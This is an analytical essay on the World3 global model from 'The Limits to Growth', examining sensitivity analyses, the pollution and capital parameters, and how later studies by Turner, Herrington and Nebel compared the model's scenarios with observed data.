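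Donella Meadows thought that forecasting the distant future was impossible in principle, because it depends on decisions that people have not yet made. A global model could offer only "conditional, imprecise predictions" about the system's general tendency under a given set of policies. Meadows and colleagues compare this to a doctor who warns a smoker of a heart attack. The warning is useful even though the doctor cannot say when the attack will happen or how bad it will be. However, the comparison overstates the modellers' evidence, because doctors have the records of many smokers, while the modellers had only one world to study and it had not collapsed.

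She believed that World3 captured the system's basic tendencies correctly, except in the parts of the unstable runs where collapse sets in. In a concession that has received little attention, she said that her team almost certainly did not know enough to represent how the world would respond to a complete reversal of historic trends. So she was defending the claim that growth overshoots its limits, not the details of the decline that follows. The graphs in *The Limits to Growth* still continue the curves through the decline to 2100.

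People read the results as forecasts from the start. The 1971 review referred to disasters that the computer predicted, and reported that 10,000 copies of the "sensational" conclusions had gone to decision-makers around the world. Paul Neurath, a sociologist who attended the conference behind *Groping in the dark*, observed that millions of people had acquired a sense of possible doom without knowing what a global model was. Donella Meadows thought modellers were partly to blame. No modeller she knew claimed they could foresee the future precisely, but what they said in public and in private often implied that they soon could.

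Misreading alone is a weak objection, because authors cannot control how everyone reads them. A stronger objection is that the modellers themselves called collapse the most probable outcome of present trends, which is a prediction even without a date. To support it, they needed evidence that World3's assumptions were probably true, not just that they lead to collapse.

Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, distinguish two ways a model can be exact. It can have exact rules for calculating results, and it can have an exact link between its parts and what people observe. Mathematics and code always provide the first, which makes it easy to overlook that the second is missing. In their view, the *Limits* team had built a model of ideas, which illustrated how the team understood the world, but presented it as something more scientific. This made the book a serious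 challenge but also exposed it to criticism as a predictive model. They find that criticism somewhat unfair, since the alternatives were no better validated, but they also fault the book for a lack of humility.

A 2018 report by the UK Government Office for Science, which Dawes summarises, classifies the study in much the same way. It lists five purposes for models in order of the detail they require: analogy, illustration, understanding theory, exploring scenarios, and prediction. It discusses *The Limits to Growth* under illustration.

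Even a model of ideas can show that something is possible. Edmonds and Gershenson give the example of the economist Thomas Schelling, who placed black and white counters on a grid at random and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own colour. Segregated areas formed even when each counter needed only about 30 percent of its neighbours to match. Schelling used no data on real cities, but he showed that segregation does not require strong prejudice. World3 similarly shows that a growing economy does not necessarily adjust smoothly to its limits, because under one consistent set of assumptions the modelled economy overshoots and collapses. Guessed numbers are good enough to show that this can happen, but not to show what will probably happen.

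### What the global modellers agreed on

Participants at the October 1978 conference behind *Groping in the dark* could not agree on what to do about missing data. Meadows and colleagues summarise the two positions as "Guess" and "Leave it out", and suspect that every model contains a good deal of both.

The modellers agreed that the most important forces shaping the future are social and political, and that their models represented these forces least well. Their usual excuse was a lack of theories and data. But they also felt pressure from colleagues, particularly economists, who thought whatever could not be measured did not matter. One participant admitted that his group had left out social variables because it expected the others to laugh. The editors accepted neither excuse. Jahoda had made the same complaint about World3 in 1973, and by 1978 the modellers largely shared it.

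Sam Cole of the Sussex group, who in 1973 had called relationships without firm evidence arbitrary, had moved closer to the modellers' position. At the conference he spoke of needing to escape "an obsession with data" and suggested that modellers could use invented data to show which unmeasured variables might be important enough to study. He also thought modellers had retreated from their early ambitions to avoid criticism. But he still wanted them to make sure that each effect at least had the right direction before they added detail.

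The participants were critical of their own testing. All seven models reproduced historical data, but nobody found this impressive. Donella Meadows said that such a match was not difficult to achieve, which greatly weakens the defence that World3 follows history up to 1970. To improve testing, the participants suggested that a team keep a notebook of every doubt, guess and alternative equation, and later test each one. They also suggested that the team appoint a resident critic whom nobody can fire, and that if it tries a higher estimate of resources, it also try a lower one.

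Stuart Bremer reviewed the testing and judged that the World3 team had done more of it than any other group. But he found that almost nobody had tried different theories of how the variables are connected. Nordhaus later made the same complaint about World3.

### The condition behind the defence

Forrester wrote in *Models* that every number a modeller has to guess has a range in which the true value almost certainly lies. If the model behaves the same way across that range, a better estimate is not worth the effort. If its behaviour changes, a guess is not enough, and the modeller has to measure the quantity, keep it within a safe range in the real system, or redesign the system so that the quantity matters less.

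A company can usually do at least one of these things. For the world as a whole, nobody can measure in advance what extreme pollution does to human lifespan, but governments can try to keep pollution low. This is close to what the modellers recommended, but the reason would be caution about an unknown danger rather than a finding that collapse is likely.

Bremer also pointed out that if a model's results hardly respond to changes in its inputs, doubtful guesses do little harm, but the model is of little use for comparing moderate policies. A model whose results respond strongly can compare policies, but doubtful guesses then affect its answers too. The modellers needed World3 to respond to their policies but not to their guesses, which is possible when the two concern different inputs. But technology was both a policy and a guess, because the modellers treated cleaner production and lower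 resource use as policies that society could choose, while their critics treated continuing progress in both as a fact that World3 had wrongly left out.

In July 1971, according to the review in *International Associations*, Dennis Meadows reported that a year of empirical research by a team of ten had not altered the basic conclusions of *World Dynamics*. This could be because the conclusions did not depend on the guessed numbers, or because the team changed the numbers but kept the structure that produced the collapse. The defence succeeds only if the conclusion holds under every defensible change to the guesses, including changes to several at once.

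## Whether the collapse survives changes in the numbers

Since 1972, researchers have repeatedly tested whether World3 still collapses when its guessed numbers change. They reached opposite conclusions, partly because they used "sensitive" to mean different things.

### Three kinds of sensitivity

A model can be sensitive in its values, its behaviour mode or its policy conclusion. Suppose someone changes one input of World3 and runs it again. If population peaks at nine billion instead of seven, the values have changed. If population levels off instead of falling, the behaviour mode has changed. If society needs a different policy to prevent the fall, the policy conclusion has changed.

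A single change can affect one of these without affecting the others. Doubling the resource stock still gives overshoot and collapse, but the most urgent task becomes cutting pollution instead of saving resources. A government choosing between recycling plants and filters would call World3 sensitive to the size of the stock, but the modellers would not, because their advice to stop the growth of population and capital applies in both cases. The sensitivity of a policy conclusion therefore depends on how specific the conclusion is.

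It is easy to find output values that change a lot when the inputs change slightly, but they do little to weaken the modellers' argument. If a population is falling by 60 million a year, delaying the fall by ten years changes the figure for a given year by 600 million, even though the curve has the same shape. According to Heath and colleagues, Austin and Cottler argued in 1977 that a model this sensitive to small changes in its inputs is of "little practical interest". That is true for anyone who wants a forecast, but the modellers had said their graphs were not forecasts.

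In 1972 Meadows and colleagues wrote that the model's behaviour mode, growth followed by collapse, appeared under all the assumptions they had tested so far. They also wrote that the model was valid only for the part of each run before growth ends and collapse begins, and Donella Meadows later repeated this limit. So the claim to test is that growth overshoots and turns into a fall, and it matters much less how far the population falls afterwards.

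### Ten percent on three numbers

*Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model* (Vermeulen and De Jongh, 1976) is the best-known counter-example. Vermeulen and De Jongh changed each input by a small percentage and compared the effects on the main outputs. The most influential inputs included three from the capital sector: the capital-output ratio, the fraction of industrial output consumed, and the average lifetime of industrial capital. When they changed each of these three by 10 percent in the simulated year 1975, the population collapse disappeared.

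They tried the changes in both directions. Raising the ratio and consumption while shortening the lifetime slows industrial growth, and the opposite changes speed it up. Faster growth would use up the resources sooner, so slower growth must be what averts the collapse.

A ten percent change has a large effect under the growth formula given earlier (reinvested share ÷ capital-output ratio − 1 ÷ lifetime). Industry is the last sector to receive investment, and Sanderson (1992), in *Simulation Models of Economic, Demographic, and Environmental Interactions*, calls it the "residual claimant on capital". If farms and services take 22 percent of industrial output, a plausible figure for the 1970s, industry keeps 35 percent. Raising consumption by a tenth, from 43 to 47.3 percent, reduces industry's share to 30.7 percent.

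| Change | Share reinvested | Capital-output ratio | Lifetime (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 3.0 | 14.0 | 4.5% |
| Consumption up 10% | 30.7% | 3.0 | 14.0 | 3.1% |
| Capital-output ratio up 10% | 35.0% | 3.3 | 14.0 | 3.5% |
| Lifetime down 10% | 35.0% | 3.0 | 12.6 | 3.7% |
| All three | 30.7% | 3.3 | 12.6 | 1.4% |
| All three reversed | 39.3% | 2.7 | 15.4 | 8.1% |

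Growth reacts so strongly because it is the small difference between two large flows. With the original numbers, investment adds 11.7 percent to industrial capital each year and depreciation removes 7.1 percent. The three changes lower investment to 9.3 percent and raise depreciation to 7.9 percent, which cuts the difference by 70 percent. As a result, industry only doubles over fifty years instead of growing about ninefold.

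The formula leaves out the capital that extraction uses. With 5 percent of capital in extraction, the two growth rates fall to 3.9 and 0.9 percent. The slower economy stops growing when extraction takes 15 percent of capital, compared with 39 percent for the original one. In World3, extraction reaches 15 percent while more than two-fifths of the resources are still in the ground. Industry in the changed run therefore probably peaks early, at a low level, and then needs fewer resources, which would explain why no crash follows.

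Defenders of World3 can read the result as support for a policy of slower growth, because the test represents a society that consumes more and gets less out of its investment from 1975 on. The test cannot represent a simple error in measuring the past. If industry had grown by only 1.4 percent a year since 1900, it would have been less than three times as large by 1970, compared with 22 times at 4.5 percent, and history rules out the slower rate. The modellers' own remedy was to stop capital growth by investing only enough to replace worn-out equipment. The three changes go about 70 percent of the way to that, by cutting growth from 4.5 to 1.4 percent a year.

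The remedy isn't attractive in this form because world population was growing by about 2 percent a year in the early 1970s. With industrial growth of 1.4 percent, output per person would have fallen from the start.

Critics can read the same result as a sign that the collapse is fragile. The standard run assumes that three economic ratios will stay fixed until 2100. Kuznets had found that the capital-output ratio varied widely between countries, and nothing guarantees that the world average will stay within 10 percent of 3 for over a century. If ordinary drift in these ratios can decide whether the population collapses, the modellers needed evidence about that drift to call collapse the most probable outcome, and they did not have it. I don't see how defenders of the policy reading can answer this objection, since a society can slow down without anyone choosing it.

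The modellers knew that some combinations of inputs avoid a collapse before 2100. A September 1972 draft of their technical report, quoted by Sanderson, says it is "possible to pick a set of parameters" that lets capital and population grow through 2100, but adds that finite limits would still force a decline later. The draft's claim is weaker than the one in the book, published six months earlier, that growth would certainly stop within a century if the system did not change.

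Edmonds and Gershenson go too far in concluding from the test that the team had to tune some parameters to get the published results, because a parameter can be influential without having been tuned. The team did justify the 14-year lifetime partly by its effect on the model, but they did so to keep the model from producing a collapse in 1970, when none had happened.

Thissen's work in the 1970s also pointed to capital. *Investigations into the World3 Model* (Thissen, 1976) analysed the capital and resource sector for a Dutch project on global dynamics and found that only a few of its assumptions produce the growth and decline. In another paper in the series, Thissen (1978) found that this sector imposes its behaviour on all the others. He stabilised the model considerably with a policy "much simpler and less far-reaching" than the one the Meadows team recommended. *A sensitivity analysis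 of the Earth for all model* (2024) likewise used fewer policies to reach the favourable scenario of a successor model.

These results don't refute the advice to slow industrial growth, but they weaken the case for the rest of the package. Vermeulen and De Jongh averted the population collapse without changing how many children people want, whereas the stabilized-world scenario requires an average of two children.

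### A million runs

Whereas Vermeulen and De Jongh changed a few inputs by hand, Heath and colleagues varied all of them at once. They rewrote the 1974 version of World3 in C++, checked that it reproduced the published standard run, and ran it a million times with randomly drawn inputs. They wanted to know what the Meadows team could have learned from such an analysis in 1970.

Each input needed a range. Where the 1974 technical report contained enough data, they calculated a standard deviation from it. Otherwise they assigned one based on the number of sources: 5 to 10 percent for more than three, 10 to 15 percent for two or three, and 15 to 20 percent for a single source or intuition. They then allowed for sample size, because an average of many observations is more reliable than an average of few.

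By 2030, population varied by 3.76 billion people across the middle 90 percent of runs. Its standard deviation peaked at about 1.5 billion. The standard deviation of industrial output per person peaked at about $110 around 2000, when output per person in the standard run is $300.

Heath and colleagues also report normalised standard deviations of up to 0.43 for population, 0.54 for industrial output per person and 3.6 for persistent pollution. Each is the standard deviation divided by the variable's 1970 level, not by its level at the time. The 0.43 for population is about a fifth of the standard run's peak of seven billion. EncycloReader, an online copy of Wikipedia, puts the standard run's pollution peak at 11 times the 1970 level, so the 3.6 for pollution is about a third of the peak. Pollution is still the least certain output, but by a smaller margin than in the raw figures.

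The shapes varied much less, and runs without a sharp decline were rare. Heath and colleagues conclude that more than 95 percent of the runs followed nearly the same shape. In a sample of 100 population curves, most rose and fell roughly like the standard run, but two rose slowly until 2100 and one stayed low throughout.

This is the best evidence that the behaviour mode does not depend on exact inputs. It is also consistent with the earlier counter-example, because a combination that is easy to find by hand can still be uncommon in random draws. If each of the three capital numbers varied independently with a standard deviation of 10 percent, then by the growth formula about one run in twenty would grow at least as slowly as the run that averted the collapse.

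Heath and colleagues' support for the 95 percent figure is less convincing. They point to percentile lines, which show the level that a given percentage of runs stays below each year. These lines all rise and fall in a similar way, but different runs can lie on the same line in different years, so individual runs need not follow that pattern. If more than 5 percent of runs had kept growing to very high levels, the top line would have shown it. However, a run in which population levelled off at four billion would be hidden among the falling curves. A direct count would be more reliable, for example of the runs in which population drops by at least a quarter from its peak before 2100.

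The runs also become more alike after about 2070, when population in most of them falls towards 3.5 billion, because resources and industrial output approach zero and can't fall below it. This convergence is weak evidence about the real world, because the modellers claimed no validity for this phase of the runs.

### How far the draws reached

The result depends heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. For inputs with little data, Heath and colleagues chose a spread that would vary them without changing them by orders of magnitude. But Donella Meadows had said that estimates of the planet's limits could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction without affecting the general conclusions, and a spread of 20 percent is too narrow to test that claim. If the resource stock has a standard deviation of 20 percent, doubling it is a change of five standard deviations, which would be expected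 less than once in a million draws. The million runs may therefore include none with as many resources as BAU2.

The ranges are also centred on the Meadows team's own values, so varying the numbers within them tests for random error but not for bias, which is what the two sides argued about. The modellers wrote that they had chosen the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case, while the Sussex group thought the modellers had been far too pessimistic. If either was right, the ranges are centred in the wrong place.

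Heath and colleagues drew the inputs independently, which matters because errors in the same direction add up. In the capital example, with independent draws, one run in twenty grows as slowly as the run that averts the collapse. If the three errors always went together, about one run in six would. A team with a consistent outlook could easily make such linked errors.

Drawing the inputs independently can also exaggerate the spread. Historical growth limits which combinations of capital inputs are possible. If the true capital-output ratio is higher than 3, for example, capital must last longer or people must consume less to produce the same growth. Independent draws include some combinations that are inconsistent with this history. Heath and colleagues acknowledged that removing such runs would improve the analysis, but considered the effect negligible. The net effect of independence is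 unclear, because it probably makes the spread too wide for inputs that growth data constrain together and too narrow for guesses about conditions nobody has seen.

A more serious weakness is that the program moved all the points of a table function together. For each table in each run, it drew one random number between 0 and 1 and moved every point on the curve to that percentile of its own range. A draw of 0.2, for example, lowers every point by 0.84 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 15 percent of the value at every point, the whole curve drops by about 13 percent and bends in the same places as before.

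But the argument over the pollution tables was largely about where the curves bend. A uniform percentage shift cannot produce the redrawn lifespan curve discussed earlier, which departs from the published one only above an index of 50. A uniform drop of 13 percent would also shorten lives in a world with no pollution, which makes no sense. Varying each point separately would produce jagged curves. A better method would vary the position of the bend and the steepness of the curve beyond it.

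All million runs also used the same equations. World3 has no sector for renewable resources, and Heath and colleagues say this makes a collapse nearly certain. Sanderson goes further, arguing that even a constant population with a constant income must eventually run out of resources in World3, so the only open question is whether the collapse comes before or after 2100.

Small changes to this structure could matter more than large changes to the inputs. If renewable materials and energy replaced non-renewable ones quickly enough to cut non-renewable use by 1 percent a year, all future non-renewable use would add up to 100 years of consumption at the starting rate, so a 250-year stock would never run out. A renewable sector would not guarantee a good outcome, however. Heath and colleagues cite a 2012 energy model by Dale and colleagues in which renewable energy grows strongly but total energy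 production still drops sharply after 2060. Heath and colleagues also concede that World3's simplifications could cause larger errors than its uncertain inputs.

Sanderson concluded that modellers should study particular regions, where they can specify the equations with more confidence. His example was Anthony Picardi's 1974 MIT dissertation, which modelled a collapse that had already happened. In the Sahel, herds grew in years of good rainfall and overgrazed the common land. When drought came in the early 1970s, thousands of people died, along with many of the animals they lived on. This is evidence that overshoot and collapse can happen in a real economy, though we can infer little about the odds for the whole world from a region of nomadic herders with shared pastures.

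### Which inputs and loops matter most

Computers now allow more systematic tests than those of the 1970s. Mathilde Jochaud du Plessix, a researcher at the French computing institute Inria, and two colleagues applied several of these tests to World3 in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model* (Jochaud du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti, 2021). Her slides, *Validity and robustness of system dynamics global models* (du Plessix, 2021), give more of the results.

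They first used the Morris method, which changes one input at a time but repeats this from many different starting points. For each change, it calculates

elementary effect = (new output − old output) / change in the input

An input is influential if its effect is large on average, ignoring signs. If the effect varies greatly between starting points, the input has a non-linear effect or interacts with other inputs.

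They also used Sobol's method, which varies all inputs together and divides the variance of the output among them. The first-order index of an input X for an output Y is

S = V(E[Y | X]) / V(Y)

An input's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that the input explains by itself. Its total index also includes its interactions with other inputs. If an output is the product of two independent inputs that both average zero, the inputs together determine the output completely, but each has a first-order index of zero and only its total index is above zero.

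Sobol's method needs many runs, so researchers often use the Morris method first to narrow down the inputs. Inman, Vimmerstedt and colleagues (2018) did this for a model of the American biofuel industry in *Application of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis to a Large System Dynamics Model*. They screened 140 inputs with 3,525 runs, then needed 192,000 runs to analyse 23 of them in detail.

Jochaud du Plessix and colleagues list seven influential inputs to World3: desired family size, life expectancy, the three capital numbers, the fraction of land harvested, and the delay before pollution takes effect. All but the pollution delay are also on Vermeulen and De Jongh's 1976 list, but Jochaud du Plessix and colleagues say that Vermeulen and De Jongh reached some incorrect conclusions because they assessed the inputs too generically. Given the overlap, the two groups seem to disagree less about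 which inputs matter than about what those inputs imply. The capital lifetime and the pollution delay are also among the inputs that Nebel changed most when recalibrating World3 to recent data.

The slides show Sobol indices for population, which measure how sensitive its value is to each input. An input can explain much of the variance in population by moving the date of the collapse without preventing it. To study the behaviour mode in the same way, a researcher could score each run 1 if it collapses and 0 if it does not, then calculate how much of the variance in that score each input explains.

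The team's other method examines the behaviour mode more directly by measuring which feedback loops produce it. It calculates the model's eigenvalues, numbers that describe whether a small disturbance grows, dies away or oscillates, and then measures how much each eigenvalue changes when a loop becomes slightly stronger. In the simple formula for industrial capital, the eigenvalue is the growth rate, which investment raises and depreciation lowers. As extraction takes more capital, investment falls until the eigenvalue turns negative and industry shrinks.

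The results by sector broadly match the modellers' own explanation. The investment loop makes the capital sector unstable, and the shortage of resources then causes capital to decline. Food drives mortality, living standards drive births, and land degradation determines food production in the long run. The pollution sector is not unstable by itself, and its reinforcing loop appears only in the second half of the simulation. Du Plessix concludes that the modellers explained World3's dynamics correctly.

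This answers the suspicion that the modellers did not understand their own model, but it does not show that the same loops dominate in the real world. In June 2021 the analysis of loops across the whole model was still in progress. The October abstract describes it as done but gives no detailed results. The team planned to examine the modelling choices next, where Heath and colleagues expected the larger errors.

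### What doubling the resources shows

The modellers presented BAU2, their best-known test of a guessed number, as evidence that the collapse was robust. But the collapse in BAU2 comes from pollution, so it depends on a different set of numbers, for which the evidence was worse.

One of these numbers is nature's capacity to make pollution harmless. In World3, the time this takes rises in a straight line with the pollution index, so absorption can never exceed 25 times its 1970 rate. If emissions stay at E times their 1970 level, the index settles at

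P = 24 × E / (25 − E)

The table compares this with a world in which the maximum is 50 times the 1970 rate.

| Emissions (1970 = 1) | Pollution index, maximum of 25 | Pollution index, maximum of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 16 | 12 |
| 15 | 36 | 21 |
| 20 | 96 | 33 |
| 25 | rises without limit | 49 |

At 20 times the 1970 emissions, the first world has an index of 96, and the published lifespan curve cuts life expectancy by 72 percent. The second has an index of 33 and loses less than 7 percent. The Meadows team had no measurements that could distinguish these worlds. *The Limits to Growth* called pollution the sector with the most glaring gaps in knowledge. It listed as an open question whether the time nature needs to process a pollutant depends on how much of it there is. World3 assumes that it does, and the limit on absorption follows from that assumption.

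A higher limit would delay the simulated collapse only briefly, because pollution already ruins farmland at an index of about 20. Emissions produce this index at 11.4 times their 1970 rate if the maximum is 25, and at 14.5 times if it is 50. Emissions growing by 4 percent a year take only six years to rise from the first level to the second. A much weaker soil curve would postpone the food crisis further, but pollution would keep rising and eventually cause a collapse through the lifespan curve instead. Preventing a pollution collapse requires changing several of these numbers or stopping the growth in emissions.

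BAU2 would soon run short of resources even without any damage from pollution. Meadows and colleagues noted that the doubled resources were severely depleted by the time pollution stopped growth. The pollution tables therefore determine which crisis comes first, and removing their effects might only delay the collapse.

The next run in the 1972 book kept the doubled resource stock and added recycling. Resource shortages no longer occurred, and pollution alone stopped growth. When the team also cut emissions per unit of output, the pollution crisis disappeared and a food shortage ended growth instead. Doubling the yield of farmland relieved that shortage, but industry then expanded so much that the pollution crisis returned.

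This sequence partly supports the modellers. A collapse that can come from any of several limits is more robust than one that depends on a single limit. If each of three limits independently had a 50 percent chance of being roughly where it is in World3, the probability that at least one was there would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent.

The chances are not independent if technology keeps improving throughout the economy. Steady progress would ease the limits on resources, pollution and food together, as in the Sussex group's run to 2150. The standard run leaves out such continuing progress, so Heath and colleagues kept the rate of progress at zero in all one million runs.

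## What later data can and cannot confirm

Sensitivity tests show how World3 behaves when its numbers change, but not which numbers are right. Data from the decades since 1972 provide a partial check, and several researchers have found that the model tracks the growth of population and industry fairly well. All these data come from a period of growth, so they test the part of the model that produces growth and provide little evidence about the part that ends it. Some researchers still take the fit as support for the collapse that follows in the simulation.

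### Measuring the error

Most of the comparisons use the normalised root mean square deviation (NRMSD), which expresses a model's typical error as a fraction of the average observed value:

NRMSD = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of the data

Suppose a quantity measures 100, 110 and 120 in three successive years, and a model gives 100, 115 and 132. The errors are 0, 5 and 12. Their squares average 56.3, and the square root of that is 7.5. Dividing by the average of the data, 110, gives an NRMSD of 0.07, or a typical error of 7 percent.

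This comparison works only if the model and the data share a unit, and nobody publishes a figure for something like total persistent pollution. Researchers therefore choose a proxy, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air. They can scale the proxy to equal the model's value in a chosen year, or compare yearly growth rates instead of levels. In the example, the data grow by 10 and 9.1 percent and the model by 15 and 14.8 percent, which gives an NRMSD of 0.56. That is eight times the NRMSD for the levels of the same two series, so scores for levels and growth rates can't be compared directly. Growth rates also don't measure size, so a model with half the right amount of pollution gets a perfect score of zero if its pollution grows at the right rate.

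### Turner and the standard run

Turner, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, compared World3 with data for 1970 to 2000 and knew of no earlier comparison. He left out the years before 1970 because the modellers had used them for calibration. His proxies were calories per person for food, a United Nations index for industrial output, literacy and electricity use for services, and CO2 above its 1900 level for pollution. For resources he counted only energy, mainly fossil fuels, because he assumed metals would not run short. Estimates of the original stock vary widely, so he used a low one of 60,000 exajoules and a high one of 150,000.

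The table shows how far each scenario was from the data in 2000.

| Variable | Standard run (BAU) | Comprehensive technology (CT) | Stabilized world (SW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | 15% | 5% | −30% |
| Death rate | 40% | −10% | 0% |
| Services per person | −5 to 30% | 35 to 80% | 45 to 90% |
| Food per person | −5% | 100% | 25% |
| Industrial output per person | 5% | 35% | 10% |
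| Resources remaining | −25 to −5% | 0 to 30% | −10 to 20% |
| Pollution | 15% | −55% | −55% |

The run was still within 5 percent on industrial output and food after thirty years, which is a good result given that the team published it before most of those years had passed. The perfect score for population is partly luck, since World3 overestimates both births and deaths, and the errors cancel.

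Turner concluded that the standard run fits the data far better than the comprehensive technology (CT) and stabilized world (SW) scenarios. The poor fit of CT and SW shows mainly that nobody made the changes they assume, and Turner wrote that the comparison tests the scenarios as much as the model. He did not include BAU2, the obvious rival to the standard run.

Turner also argued that the match supports the structure of World3, because a serious flaw in one sector would spread through the feedback loops and spoil the results elsewhere. This is a good argument for the loops that were active before 2000, but the loops that cause the collapse were barely active by then. By his estimates, between 76 and 91 percent of the resources remained in 2000, too much for extraction to take a growing share of capital. In World3, pollution at its 2000 level shortens lives by only about 0.2 percent. The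 model's curves for extraction and lifespan could therefore be badly wrong at higher levels of depletion and pollution without visibly affecting the run to 2000. Turner accepted that fully confirming the model would require either the collapse itself or separate evidence that its thresholds and damage curves are accurate.

In 2012 Turner extended the comparison to forty years, found that the standard run was still the closest match, and related the simulated collapse to the debate about peak oil. Castro objected the same year that arguments for an imminent collapse are premature if they rest on simulation models, since small changes to World3's parameters can greatly alter its results. According to Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Turner replied in 2013 after repeating the critics' parameter changes. He confirmed that some runs changed significantly, but found that they still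 overshot and collapsed. Vermeulen and De Jongh had reported the opposite for population, so the two sides may have judged different variables.

Turner's reply defended the claim that a collapse comes, but Castro had doubted that it was near. If slightly different numbers in the model give much the same results up to 2010 but a turning point decades later, a good match with the data up to 2010 cannot show when a collapse would come. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) repeats this objection.

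### Four scenarios with nearly the same past

Herrington also describes a 2015 recalibration of World3-03 by Pasqualino and three colleagues, who concluded that society had invested more in services, food production and pollution control than BAU2 assumes. The calibration used no pollution data. It raised industry's capital-output ratio from 3 to 3.64, which suggests more pollution control because World3 assumes that cleaner technology makes capital less productive. Diminishing returns would also raise the ratio.

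Pasqualino and colleagues also fitted the model to the years 1995 to 2012 twice, first with resource depletion and pollution switched off and then with both switched on. Both fits gave a capital-output ratio of 3.64 and a corresponding ratio for services of 0.58. The model therefore fits these 18 years with practically the same economic values whether or not it includes those limits.

Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model with the data available in 2019, using ten variables. She added BAU2 as one of the four scenarios and used discarded plastic as a second proxy for pollution. A scenario earned a point for each variable on which it matched the data best and stayed within set tolerances, and tied scenarios each earned a point. CT scored 7, BAU2 6, BAU 4 and SW 3. BAU, which had matched best in Turner's comparison, came third, partly because Herrington used a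 later version of World3, in which the scenarios separate later.

These counts depend on small differences. On human welfare, for example, all four scenarios were within 4 percent of the data, but only CT got the point. Its change over the last five years was 40 percent too small, within the 50 percent tolerance, while BAU2's was 62 percent too small. *Update to Limits to Growth*, the master's thesis Herrington published under her birth name (Branderhorst 2020), warns that a few more years of data could nullify or even reverse the ranking. The 20 percent tolerance for values is also generous. With population growing by 1 percent a year, a scenario could be 18 years early or late and still pass.

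BAU2 starts with twice the resources of BAU, so the same consumption should use up only half as large a fraction of them. It is puzzling, then, that Herrington reports the same resource curve for both scenarios because each curve starts at 1 in 1900. As it stands, her comparison cannot distinguish the two scenarios by the fraction of resources left.

Her figures for recent change contain clearer evidence, which is not visible in the counts. Industrial output per person had almost stopped growing in BAU by the end of the comparison, while the real figure was still rising. In BAU2 and CT, it was growing at between a third of the observed rate and slightly more than the full rate, depending on the proxy. Food per person was falling in all four scenarios, while the world's calorie supply per person kept growing. Herrington notes that small movements in the data can inflate such errors, but they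 cannot reverse their direction. So industrial growth appears to stop too early in BAU, and food per person declines too early in every scenario.

According to the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth model* (2022), Herrington again found in a follow-up paper that the data were close to several scenarios, including one with a pollution crisis. We would expect this if the scenarios have barely begun to diverge.

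### Fitting the model to the data

Nebel and three colleagues changed World3-03 to fit the data better. They chose 35 parameters for a program to adjust and eight data series to compare the model with. Starting from BAU2's values, the program tried about 60 values for one parameter, kept the one that gave the lowest total error, and moved on to the next parameter, going through the list repeatedly. The total error was a weighted average of the eight NRMSDs.

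| Series | Weight | BAU | BAU2 | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.0 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.5 | 0.806 | 1.546 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | 0.7 | 1.059 | 0.991 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.387 | 0.337 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.757 |
| Services per person | 0.5 | 0.929 | 1.010 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | 0.7 | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.178 |
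| Ecological footprint | 0.7 | 0.462 | 0.334 | 0.343 |
| Total | | 0.3318 | 0.3474 | 0.2719 |

The total error fell by 18 percent compared with BAU, mostly because of better fits for industrial output, services and pollution. The fits for food and resources got slightly worse, and the error for human welfare doubled. This trade is questionable because researchers can compare World3-03's welfare index directly with the United Nations' Human Development Index, but have to use an education index as a proxy for all services and CO2 as a proxy for all pollution.

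The total also mixes the two kinds of score described above, because Nebel compared population, welfare and the footprint by level and the other five series by growth rate. A score near 1 for growth rates is poor. For example, if the food supply per person grew steadily, a model in which it never changed would score exactly 1. The recalibrated model therefore predicts growth in the food supply per person hardly better than assuming no growth would.

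Nebel tried two other sets of weights, got a higher average error with both, and took this as a sign that the original weights were reasonable. But one of these sets gave less weight to population, which has by far the smallest error. That change raises the average error even if the model fits as well as before.

Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe:

| Parameter | Default | Recalibrated |
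|---|---|---|
| Delay before pollution takes effect | 20 years | 116 years |
| Labour participation | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Time to develop urban and industrial land | 10 years | 0.5 years |
| Delay in perceiving a food shortage | 2 years | 0.6 years |
| Initial resources (trillion units) | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Potential farmland (billion hectares) | 3.2 | 4.2 |

In the equations listed by WorldDynamics, the labour force is the population aged 15 to 64 multiplied by the participation fraction, so a value of 1.02 means that the labour force is larger than that age group. The search allowed this because it widened a parameter's range whenever the best value lay at the edge, and it did not cap the fraction at 1. The impossible value shows that the search selected numbers because they reduced the error, whether or not they were realistic, but it does not invalidate the whole run.

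The search also raised the toxicity index by 11 percent, the emission factor by 10 percent and the fraction of resources that ends up as pollution by 3 percent. Only the product of the three affects the results, and it rose by 26 percent.

The lifetime of industrial capital probably does not belong among the most heavily changed parameters, although it shows the largest change in Nebel's table, from 2 years to 15.24. The starting value in the table is almost certainly a mistake, because the original World3 uses 14 years. With a lifetime of 2 years, half of all industrial capital would wear out every year while investment added only about 12 percent, and industry would almost disappear within a decade. Nebel also writes that the capital parameters did not change much, which fits a 9 percent rise from 14 years but not a sevenfold rise from 2. World3 uses a lifetime of 2 years for agricultural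 inputs, so the team may have copied the wrong line.

The pollution delay matters more for the conclusions. Suppose that emissions grow at a steady rate g. World3's delay of T years then makes pollution lower than it would be without a delay, by a factor of

(1 + gT/3)³

When emissions grow steadily, the length of the pollution delay does not affect the growth rate of pollution, only its level. With growth of 3.5 percent a year, a delay of 20 years divides pollution by 1.9, and a delay of 116 years divides it by 13. Pollution is therefore about a seventh as high with the longer delay, but a comparison of growth rates cannot detect the difference. Real emissions have not grown so steadily, so the data constrain the delay slightly. In the recalibrated run, pollution peaks about 50 years later than in BAU, and resource depletion causes the collapse. Whether pollution or depletion comes first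 therefore depends heavily on the delay, and growth rates are weak evidence of its length.

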